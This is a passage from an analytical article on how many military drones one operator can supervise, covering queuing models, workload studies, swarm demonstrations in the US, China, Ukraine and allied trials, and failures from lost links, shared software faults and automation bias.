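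The fan-out formula gives 600 ÷ 15 + 1, or 41, for these drones. At roughly that number, the operator has no spare time and waits become very long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping to 70 per cent would allow 28 drones.

A queuing model can also cover a mixed group of vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one person supervises aircraft, surface boats and undersea vehicles. Fan-out treats all vehicles alike, but a queuing model can add up the time each type demands. If twelve aircraft each need 10 seconds every five minutes and six boats each need a minute every 15 minutes, each type takes 40 per cent of the operator's time, for a total of 80 per cent. An urgent request from an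 aircraft may have to wait behind a one-minute request from a boat, so the software should put urgent requests first.

### When many drones need help at once

The queueing calculation assumes that the drones' problems are unrelated, but jamming, fog or a software fault can affect all of them together. If 30 drones lose satellite navigation at the same moment and each needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator takes seven and a half minutes to deal with them, even if nothing else happens. Averaged over an hour, this adds only 12.5 percentage points to the share of time the operator is busy.

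*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates from trials with single robots that one person helping ten of them would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It similarly warns that these averages set no limit on how many alerts could come at once or how long a robot might wait.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

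Researchers also measure mental workload, because the time an operator spends busy doesn't show how hard the work is. Many use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on demands such as effort, time pressure and frustration. On the Bedford scale, pilots rate how much spare mental capacity they had. Both are cheap, but people usually fill them in after the task, when they may have forgotten a short period of difficult work.

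Sensors can track workload continuously through signs such as heart rate and speech, although stress and movement affect these too. Another method is to give the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic. If operators solve more sums with a new interface and the drones perform as well as before, the interface has probably freed some of their attention.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the most direct test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, hide the display and ask the operator questions such as how many drones have stopped and why. In the alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness. SART is easier to use outside a simulator, but operators can't lower their ratings to account for problems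 they haven't noticed.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people rated their awareness of hazards higher with touch cues, alone or combined with a visual display, than with a visual display alone. The touch cues did not add to workload, which is promising for operators whose eyes are already busy. But because the study used SART, which relies on self-ratings, a freeze test would be needed to confirm that people were actually more aware.

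### OFFSET and the hundred robots

The first workload measurements of one person directing a large swarm of real robots in a town come from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

The researchers studied the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small aircraft and ground robots through a mock town, where printed tags stood for clues, civilians and enemies. Some shifts added simulated vehicles. The commander launched prepared plans and assigned tasks to groups, and software usually chose the robots to carry them out. In Oregon State University's *one person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, Adams describes this as selecting plays and adjusting them slightly.

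Over twelve shifts, sensors on the commanders produced 12,181 usable workload estimates, one every five seconds. About 3 per cent of them counted as overload, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours.

That average includes a much harder period on 16 November, when the team was performing for official visitors and tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 different robots, and 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. For the rest of the shift the figure was below 5 per cent.

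The longest unbroken overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to give orders while the team restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles was therefore a poor guide to how hard the work was. One commander recalled "flying blind" on an occasion when position reports were at least half a minute out of date.

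Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles also increased their workload. When real and simulated aircraft were mixed, the software would assign either kind to a task. One commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing near the real ones. Their reports support the case for giving orders to groups, provided that the software chooses vehicles well.

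The experiment also shows how self-ratings can miss the worst moments. The evaluator asked for ratings about every ten minutes. On the day of the network failures, only one planned rating coincided with a high estimate, and nobody recorded it because of the distraction at the time.

The sensor estimates also have weaknesses. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload. The software that turned the readings into estimates was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical work. The 3 per cent figure is best treated as approximate, and the changes within a shift are more informative than the exact level.

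The "one person" in the title had a lot of help from others, who watched for safety, changed batteries, relayed messages and ran the computer that passed on the orders. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The figure of 100 counts all the different vehicles used during a shift. Fewer were active at any moment because the aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

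OFFSET shows that an expert with the right software and support can direct a swarm of this size. The researchers didn't compare performance across a planned range of swarm sizes, so we can't conclude from their work that 100 is a safe number for an ordinary operator.

### Newer experiments

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *FleetScape*, though with smaller groups and only in simulation. They asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. The pilots saw a miniature three-dimensional city through a headset and could take over any one drone. Each session lasted seven minutes, with three pauses for questions.

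| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' condition (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload on the Bedford scale (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fan-out formula gave 10.6 drones per pilot. Total output was highest with 15 drones, which covered about 480 of the 532 points, compared with about 380 for 10 drones. Output per drone fell, but this may be partly because there were too few points left to inspect. However, the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble had already fallen sharply between 5 and 10 drones.

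A force could therefore draw different limits from the same data depending on whether it cared only about coverage or about catching dangerous faults. One licensed pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The averages are rough because there were only six participants, but the gap between output and awareness is large enough to take seriously. Xu and colleagues expect real flights to be harder because of delays, poor video and greater risk.

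With 15 drones, the pilots mostly stopped improving the plan and dealt with alerts instead. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of progress, collisions, lost positions and batteries. Several wanted to plan more before take-off or to control drones in groups, which would reduce the number of decisions during the flight.

The number of drones can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, workload tended to stay higher than for people who had been watching the smaller number all along. After a small rise, it tended to be the same or lower. These effects disappeared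 when the number jumped by eight or more, and large increases made people less accurate.

Hunt and colleagues used the task to measure how well people keep track of a group, but it is far from real supervision, where software would normally report a missing drone. They consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because so much depends on the operator's task and the interface.

Assistants built on language models or other AI might raise the limit by answering some of the drones' questions. *GURU* (2026), for example, proposes a hierarchy of AI agents for supervising teams of aircraft. The benefit depends on how much work is left for the operator. In the example of 30 drones that keep an operator busy 75 per cent of the time, an assistant might handle the easier half of the questions. If the harder half take 25 seconds each, and the operator spends five seconds checking each of the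 assistant's answers, the operator is still busy 75 per cent of the time. Skipping the checks would save time but risk automation bias. A fair trial would give the same operators the same events with and without the assistant, measure the time they spend and count the errors they miss.

### Setting a limit

Regulators sometimes set the limit. Under US civil rules for small drones, one person may not fly more than one at a time without a waiver. GURU fairly describes this as a legal constraint, not a universal technical limit. A force that wants one person to supervise more drones needs its own limit, and it should set one for each task, because the same ten drones may be easy to supervise over empty sea and impossible near a busy port.

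The first step is to write down what the drones must achieve and how long each kind of question can safely wait. Trials must then measure how often questions arise and how long ordinary operators take to answer them. With the earlier figures of one 15-second question per drone every ten minutes, and an operator who is busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, one person can supervise at most 28 drones.

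The next step is to repeat the calculation for the busiest period the force expects. Suppose that when a fishing fleet leaves harbour, each drone sends the operator a question every 200 seconds, and each question takes 20 seconds to answer. Each drone then takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the limit falls to seven.

The planner then considers failures that could affect every drone at once. If all the drones lose navigation and each can hold its position safely for two minutes, an operator who needs 20 seconds per drone can help six in time. Allowing 20 seconds to notice the problem reduces that to five. In this hypothetical example, the safe number is less than a fifth of the number calculated from the ordinary workload.

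Better design can raise the number again. If one order can send the whole group to a safe holding area, the shared fault no longer sets the limit, and the operator can supervise seven. A second operator may also help. Two people sharing the questions from 60 drones would keep the average wait to about 19 seconds, compared with 45 if each handled 30 separately. That assumes either can pick up any question without first taking time to understand the situation. When OFFSET's two commanders shared a swarm on the last day, one felt that the workload had fallen, while the other felt that it had risen because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what.

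The limit still needs a margin, because people get tired and no trial covers every situation. *From One to Many* (2024) found that tasks with more active robots felt harder, particularly in longer sessions, so a seven-minute test can't establish a limit for a three-hour shift. The force should test operators with typical training for a full shift, both at the proposed number of drones and at a few more. If performance collapses with one more drone, the limit is too high. Even if operators handle the worst case in 30 out of 30 independent trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

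Finally, whoever sets the limit also needs a rule for when conditions worsen and the operator has too many drones. Some drones could return to base, or a colleague could take them over. The findings of Hunt and colleagues suggest handing drones over early and a few at a time, since a sudden increase may make the colleague less accurate. The findings also suggest giving the first operator time to recover before adding drones again.

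## Reading demonstrations and combat reports

A force can test how many drones its own operators can supervise. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, short videos and news reports, which usually give a single ratio, such as 96 drones to one person. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what that person did and who else was working.

### Questions to ask of any claim

| Question | Why it matters |
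|---|---|
| What did the operator decide? | Picking every target takes much more work than approving a finished plan |
| What did people set in advance? | A map or route from the day before may contain most of the decisions |
| How many drones flew at once? | The figure may be a design limit or a total for the whole day |
| Who launched, recovered and repaired the drones, and who watched for safety? | The software may have moved work to other people |
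| Did anyone disrupt the links? | Drones that coordinate by radio may stop coordinating under jamming |
| Were the targets real, and did they move? | A parked dummy is easier to find than a vehicle whose crew is hiding it |
| How many attempts failed? | A promotional video usually shows only a good one |

Human work done before take-off is easy to overlook. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. If every new area needs a new map, drawing it is part of the human workload.

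The number of drones in a report may be only the number planned. Before the OFFSET exercise of November 2021, Janes reported that two companies would each try to have one operator control more than 200 air and ground drones. The study that followed was about a swarm of 100.

The wording of a report often shows how far along a project is. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system meant to let one operator control a group of drones. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli company Aeronautics says it has already demonstrated such control. Aeronautics' claim is stronger, but the company is describing its own product.

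Reports rarely mention failed attempts. Suppose each of three drones hits its target 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three will hit in about one attempt in three, but a team that makes five attempts has an 88 per cent chance of filming at least one run in which all three hit.

### How a full staff count changes the ratio

Suppose one operator directs 20 drones in a test. Four people launch them and change their batteries, two mechanics repair them, a technician looks after the radios, and two observers watch for danger. With ten people involved, the ratio is two drones per person instead of 20. If only 12 drones fly at a time while the others charge, the ratio falls to 1.2.

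This count may be too harsh, because a unit at war might not need the two observers. Without them, eight people run the 20 drones. The fairest comparison is with the same job done without the software. If every drone had its own pilot and the other seven people stayed, the job would take 27 people, so the software would save 19 of them, or 70 per cent. If only 12 drones ever flew at once, 12 pilots would be enough, and the software would save 11 people out of 19.

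### The Florida test

Two accounts from January 2026 almost certainly describe the same event, a strike in Florida by one operator with several drones. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) puts the test at Camp Blanding on 8 January. The Pentagon video mentioned earlier shows this test, in which one drone led three others towards inflatable tanks. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to try out new ways of fighting with AI.

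Auterion (2026) announced that, at the same site and in a preview of the same project, one operator had commanded three drones against three targets. The numbers match if the leader drone did not strike anything. DefenseScoop also lists Auterion among the companies whose technology was used.

Reports give different dates because Auterion's announcement has a dateline of 13 January but came out on 19 January. Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026) gives 13 January as the day of the test, probably because of that dateline. A reader could easily conclude that the United States held two such tests in a week.

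The accounts also disagree about who ran the test. According to Auterion's own page, service members from four branches observed it. *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), Autonomy Global's reprint of the announcement, says they "conducted" it. A test is better evidence if soldiers use the product themselves than if they watch a company's staff use it. A defence official told DefenseScoop that special operations forces, Air Force bomb-disposal staff and Marines had participated, so troops did more than watch, but it isn't clear who held the controls.

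MEXC's *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, a repost of a Forbes article by David Hambling, reports that the operator clicked on each of the three targets and the drones did the rest. The operator therefore didn't have to fly the drones, but still had to make a decision for every target. Hambling expected operators to be hitting 30 targets at a time soon. If each choice took ten seconds, choosing 30 targets separately would take five minutes, so an operator in a hurry might choose less carefully or let the software choose.

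Auterion describes the setting as "contested" and "operationally realistic", but the targets were stationary inflatable tanks, and neither the company nor the Pentagon official described any jamming. The official did not say whether the drones used AI. Auterion says the test "validated" its ratio of operators to targets, but three hits are weak evidence. Drones that hit only 37 per cent of the time would still hit three out of three about one time in twenty, and three drones running the same software on the same day are not really independent trials.

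Nobody has published a count of the staff. Besides the three military groups, a drone association helped administer the test. If each of those four sent only one person, there would be one person for every drone. Some of the staff were probably there only because the test used live explosives, so a unit in the field might need fewer.

### Larger American groups

Auterion has flown bigger swarms in other trials. In November 2025 it used its software in a group of 20 small drones at an Army exercise in Hawaii, and the next month it showed ten aircraft from three manufacturers working together in Munich, according to Janes. *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026) quotes Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, as saying the company has also shown swarms of 22 with the Marine Corps.

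The engagement in the Hawaii trial was smaller than the headline number suggests. Auterion describes a simulated attack on four light vehicles designated by the operator. The company also took less than a week to train five soldiers to use the swarm. This may be the more useful result, since Meier's main argument for swarms is that Western forces can't train 10,000 drone pilots. It would be more convincing if the soldiers could still use the system months later without the company's engineers nearby.

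Meier told Biggs that Auterion is also building a system to let a commander direct many groups at once, and that this coordination "right now does not exist". So even the company's account doesn't support adding several swarms of 20 together to get the most drones one person can control.

Ordinary units have worked with much smaller groups of drones. DefenseScoop reported that an Army troop was testing 11 drones, three of them connected by software so that one operator could fly them together. If each of the other eight needed its own operator, the troop would need nine operators.

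The Pentagon is more cautious in its contracting documents than in its publicity. *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's March request for proposals as saying that the country "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated, low-cost robots. Each entrant in a follow-up trial in June had to operate at least four drones at once. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, some to demonstrate and others only to observe. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results.

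Anyone assessing those results should ask which settings the drones used. The Pentagon wanted software that could adjust its confidence thresholds (the level of confidence it needs before reporting that it has recognised something) during a mission. A team could therefore quote the detections from a flight with a low threshold and the false alarms from one with a high threshold, even though no single setting would achieve both figures.

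### China's 96 and 200 drones

The largest Chinese claim is that one soldier "can control" over 200 fixed-wing aircraft that take off together from several vehicles. It comes from a programme on CCTV, China's state broadcaster, about a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology. The claim reached many English-speaking readers third-hand. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried a syndicated report of a South China Morning Post article about the programme.

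"Can control" describes an ability, and the report doesn't state that 200 drones flew together in the test. The footage showed researchers, not a lone soldier, monitoring several drones on a screen. To address jamming, the team tested its software under electromagnetic interference, according to Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, who said the drones could still plan routes and search an area. Those conditions are harder than any reported from Florida, but the account gives no success rate.

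The figure of 96 refers to Atlas, a separate system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) relays a state media announcement of Atlas's first "full-process" demonstration in March 2026. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a 79-second news item, shows drones taking off, an operator at work and an engineer saying that the swarm has identified a command vehicle by itself.

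According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and one command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96. The headline number is therefore the capacity of two full launchers and may not be the number that flew. A complete set would have two launch vehicles, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. If each had a crew of two, eight people would run 96 drones, or 12 per person. That would still be a very good ratio if the drones did useful work and the operator could supervise them.

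The operator may not be supervising the drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes the system's engineers as saying that the drones "operate entirely on their own without human controls". If that is true, the figure of 96 doesn't show how many drones one person can supervise, because one person can launch any number of drones that need no further input. To demonstrate fan-out, the company would have to show the operator noticing problems and changing what the drones did. CCTV compared the system to flying 100 kites on one string, which also suggests that the operator can't control each drone individually.

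Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry add some credibility to the figure. Those claims make the technology more plausible, but they can't confirm a number for a particular system, and Hosford notes that at least one of the companies is probably seeking military contracts.

### Allied trials

British, Australian and American soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, during a three-week experiment in 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* reports that operators launched up to six drones at a time to search woodland, compared with two in earlier exercises. Software divided each search area among the drones, which sent images back to the soldiers. An Australian drone operator called the AI "pretty simple".

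The article refers to operators in the plural and doesn't give the number of people per group, so the trial isn't evidence that one person supervised six drones. Australian government engineers also worked alongside the soldiers. However, the trial took place in almost continuous rain, a useful test that many promotional demonstrations avoid.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes two weeks of preparation and planning, followed by a week in which the three countries took turns to fly. It presents the exchange of data between the countries' swarms as the main achievement. Each swarm sent what it found to its own country's server, which shared it with the other two countries. The trial also required the countries to agree on what a swarm may and may not do. Shared data and agreed rules are important for forces that fight together, but they have little to do with how many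 drones one person can handle.

During the trial, the teams repeatedly corrected the AI models used to find targets among the trees, and the models improved. A model corrected repeatedly in one wood will probably do better there than in a new one, just as a failure forecast is more accurate for aircraft in its training data. A fair test would use another site and objects new to the models. The soldiers finished with assessed missions, but neither government's account includes the scores.

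Next year's organisers plan to mix real and virtual drones to reach the size of swarm that a force might use in combat. This is a sensible way to load an operator with work at low cost, but it will make the total easy to misread, because virtual drones don't add to the work of changing batteries.

In Sweden, the defence company Saab has been involved in a programme to pair drone swarms with ground troops. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send video of snowy forests to operators on the ground. This shows the drones flying together and transmitting, but not who watches the ten feeds. If software watches them and alerts a soldier, the trial report should include what the software missed, and if soldiers watch them, the report should include those soldiers in the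 staff count.

### Surface and undersea cases

The best surface example comes from combat. RUSI's commentary reports that Ukraine has launched small aircraft from uncrewed boats and destroyed costly air defences, in the kind of raid that commandos once made in inflatable boats. This shows that boats and aircraft can work together against a real enemy, but the commentary gives no crew numbers, so we can't tell whether one person controlled both. Even with one operator for the boat and a separate pilot for every aircraft, such a raid would keep the attacking force's people out of danger.

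Undersea work is at an earlier stage. In 2021, Harvard engineers reported that seven fish-shaped robots could gather, circle and search together in a tank, using cameras to follow each other's blue lights. No operator steered them, so they were a swarm in the strict sense. But the tank had almost no current, and its clear water let the robots see each other, which murky coastal water may not.

For a group of military undersea drones, the most important missing figure is usually how often the operator can reach them. Suppose one person supervises six drones, and each surfaces for ten minutes every four hours to exchange messages by radio. If they surface at random times, the operator is out of radio contact with all six for more than three-quarters of the mission. Calling this "one operator controlling six drones" is accurate only in that the operator planned the mission and can occasionally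 change it.

### Ukraine and the meaning of "swarm"

Swarm software can be designed to control far more drones than it normally does in use. Ukrainian forces use software from the company Swarmer that is designed to manage up to 690 drones. As of 2025, the company had tested it successfully with up to 25 and was preparing for a test with 100. A typical combat group had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs.

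The crew also had three people: an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator set the area, ordered strikes based on the reconnaissance drone's video and could call off the mission, while the software decided when each bomber would act. That is one crew member per drone, not counting the drivers and technicians who support every team. The software may still have been worth having if it made the three drones work together better, but that is a different benefit from saving staff.

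Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones*, an article for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, that swarm systems are already reshaping warfare. They write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, many of them under jamming. That is about 110 missions a day. They disclose that they develop such systems, so they have direct knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in the conclusion.

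The 100,000 figure counts missions that the software supported, including any flown with a single drone. If one in a hundred involved several drones coordinating with each other, that would be about 1,000 swarm missions, or roughly one a day, which would show that swarms are in use but not that they are common. Auterion's 30,000 kits for Ukraine are also not a count of drones used in swarms. Hambling wrote in January 2026 that Auterion drones with individual AI targeting were destroying Russian vehicles daily, while the company's swarm software might first be used in combat there within months.

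RUSI's Robert Tollast, by contrast, writes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a swarm. Fink and Westlake use the word when one operator supervises several drones that navigate, exchange information and divide up tasks. Tollast reserves it for collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. A group of three drones that divides up its bombing runs meets Fink and Westlake's definition but may not meet Tollast's.

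Reports of famous attacks have the same problem. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine used 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like", while Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* attributes Ukraine's approach to audacity and contrasts it with research on groups that adapt. The total doesn't show how many drones each person controlled. DefenseScoop notes that Israel reportedly used the first authentic drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine began.

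The remaining disagreement is about scale, where Tollast has the stronger case on public evidence. His history also gives a reason to be cautious about large demonstrations. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and three fighter jets released about 100 small drones in a test in 2016. A decade later, most of the coordinated groups publicly recorded in combat are still much smaller. Tollast thinks the technology has improved, though, because cheap drones can now carry computers that the early ones lacked.

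Tollast thinks planners preoccupied with fully autonomous swarms miss simpler gains, such as one team using a planning app to direct tens of long-range drones. Fink and Westlake want NATO to build coordinated drones into its doctrine, buying and training. All three favour getting such systems to troops soon, so a government could act on either view without settling what counts as a swarm.

To settle the question of scale, Ukraine would have to publish how many missions used several drones that adjusted to each other without being ordered to, along with the group size, the full crew and the number of failures. It has good reasons to withhold this information during a war.

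## Keeping control when links, software or attention fail

Unlike most demonstrations, accident investigations and laboratory experiments record what happened when a link dropped, software went wrong or a person trusted bad advice.

### When the link drops

Every drone needs a lost-link behaviour, which is what it does by prior programming when it can no longer reach its operator. The operator may see only a frozen picture or a position that has stopped updating. There are four basic choices:

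| Choice | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone knows where it is and the way back is clear | Navigation has failed too, or many drones arrive at once |
| Wait in place | The link soon comes back | Fuel runs low, or other traffic needs the space |
| Continue the mission | The task is harmless and needs no new information | The situation has changed since the last order |
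| End the mission by landing, stopping or ditching | Nobody is underneath or close by | A boat stops in a shipping lane, or an aircraft comes down near people |

Many drones combine the choices, for example by waiting and then returning. A small aircraft that is 20 minutes from home with 35 minutes of battery left could wait ten minutes and keep a five-minute reserve. Another at the same distance with 28 minutes left could wait only three minutes with the same reserve, so one timer for the whole group would be wrong for at least one of them.

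A sensible automatic response to a lost link can still lead to a crash when the link returns. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an MQ-9 Reaper drone landing at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023. The pilot had touched down normally and moved the throttle to idle when the link dropped for 15 seconds. The software applied full power and took off again to get clear of the ground, as its designers intended. Six seconds after lift-off the link returned, and control went back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The aircraft stalled four seconds later. The pilot then applied full throttle but raised the nose too steeply, which worsened the stall. The crash destroyed the $21.5 million aircraft.

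Crews are supposed to match their throttle to the software's setting or switch off the ground terminal, so that a returning link can't take over. The investigators blamed the lost link and the crew's failure to follow this procedure. But in another Reaper accident, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot ordered the terminal switched off just after the aircraft left the ground. The aircraft never rose above 18 feet before hitting the runway, and investigators called the decision to cut the link the primary cause.

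A safer design might keep the software in control after the link returns until the pilot accepts control with suitable settings. Reconnecting drones a few at a time could also help an operator who has lost contact with a whole group. Volunteers in the experiments by Hunt and colleagues often said that large jumps in the number of drones surprised, disoriented or panicked them.

An enemy can cause some of these failures by jamming or deception. Jamming shows up as missing data, such as frozen video or a lost satellite position. Deception is harder to notice because false data keeps arriving and looks normal. A drone receiving false position data may report that it is flying home while it heads somewhere else. A second source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, can reveal the error.

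The hardest choice is whether a drone should continue an attack after losing contact with its operator. Suppose an operator approves a target and the link drops when the drone is still ten minutes away. If, in one case in 20, something happens in that time that would have made the operator call off the attack, such as a civilian vehicle stopping beside the target, then ten out of 200 such attacks would go ahead when a person would have stopped them. Drones that always broke off would avoid this, but an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link.

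The British Army presents AI-powered swarms as a way to cope with blocked signals, provided each swarm has clear rules before it acts. Rules written in advance can't cover every situation, and the longer a drone flies after the last human decision, the more likely it is to meet one that the rules don't cover.

### The same fault in every vehicle

Twenty drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a certain fishing boat for a military one. The average number of mistakes is the same whether the drones err independently or together, but the risks are very different:

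| | Independent errors | One common error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 64 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance that five or more are wrong | 0.3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance that all 20 are wrong | Practically zero | 5 per cent |
| Chance that most of any three drones are wrong | 0.7 per cent | 5 per cent |

Independent errors happen more often than shared ones but are easier to catch, because one drone's output differs from the rest and gives the operator a reason to check. When all 20 drones make the same error, their outputs match, and an operator could easily mistake that for strong confirmation.

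Putting different recognition software on half the drones helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. Programs trained on the same images may share a weakness. The British, Australian and American swarm trial included work on sharing training data, which should improve each country's recognition software but could also lead all three countries' software to make the same mistakes.

A software fault destroyed a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter built for the US Air Force, shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force. The announcement doesn't explain how the error got through earlier tests. The same error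 could have destroyed several aircraft if a group had been taking off together.

Other faults appear only when vehicles or programs interact. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters reported that the boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. In a test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

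An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. A drone boat needs to detect a stopped boat nearby with its own sensors, because a boat with a software fault may be unable to report that it has stopped.

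Drones can also mislead each other by repeating the same report. Suppose a boat has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and one drone's sighting raises that to 50 per cent. A second, independent sighting of the same strength would raise it to 90 per cent. If the second drone only relays the first one's report, the chance is still 50 per cent, but software that counts the report twice will calculate 90 per cent. Counting it a third time gives 99 per cent. To prevent this, every report should identify the sensor that made the original sighting.

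### False health data and bad updates

Maintenance and drone control can depend on the same readings. A mechanic uses a drone's battery and motor data to decide whether it can fly, and an orchestrator can use the same data to decide how far to send it. If an attacker or a faulty sensor corrupts the data, both may make the wrong decision. False fault reports could ground healthy drones, and data that hides a fault could lead the orchestrator to send a failing drone on one of the longest routes.

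Misleading health data can contribute to accidents even without an attacker. Ten days before the Kanoya crash, mechanics replaced an antenna and its cable on the Reaper because of a weak signal, and the aircraft passed its check. It passed again the day before the crash, after the antenna had been slow to turn towards the ground station. After the crash, the manufacturer found that the new cable had a damaged connector and had almost completely failed. The link problems the crew had every day during the deployment were better evidence of the aircraft's condition than the passed checks.

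False data can also reach the controls directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Reaper that crashed in 2013 after its navigation systems failed and invalid data about its orientation reached the autopilot. The aircraft became uncontrollable, and the crew then lost the link.

Even when most of a drone's sensors provide accurate data, that data may miss an ordinary broken part. Air Combat Command blamed a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit for the loss of a $23.6 million Reaper on 31 August 2025. Task & Purpose reported that the pilot glided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing, and that the engine was newly installed. A forecast based only on wear would have rated the engine as low risk.

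A compromised software update could do more harm than any of these faults because it could reach every vehicle. The published accounts attribute none of these accidents to a cyberattack, so they can't show how likely such an attack is. Digital signatures let a drone reject an update that doesn't come from its supplier, but they don't help if an attacker alters the software before the supplier signs it.

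Updating a few drones first limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose an update causes a failure once every 50 flight hours on average. If two drones out of 40 try it for 50 hours each, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one failure occurs before the other 38 receive it. A trial gives much weaker protection against malicious code that stays inactive while it runs. A force therefore also needs a trusted copy of the previous version and basic safety limits that an update can't change. It can check health data against physical measurements too, for example by comparing a battery's reported charge with how long the drone can hover.

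### Too much trust and too little

Even when links and software work, the operator may accept bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot, which had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8 per cent, little better than chance.

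Automation bias was much weaker in a more recent experiment. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, they switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

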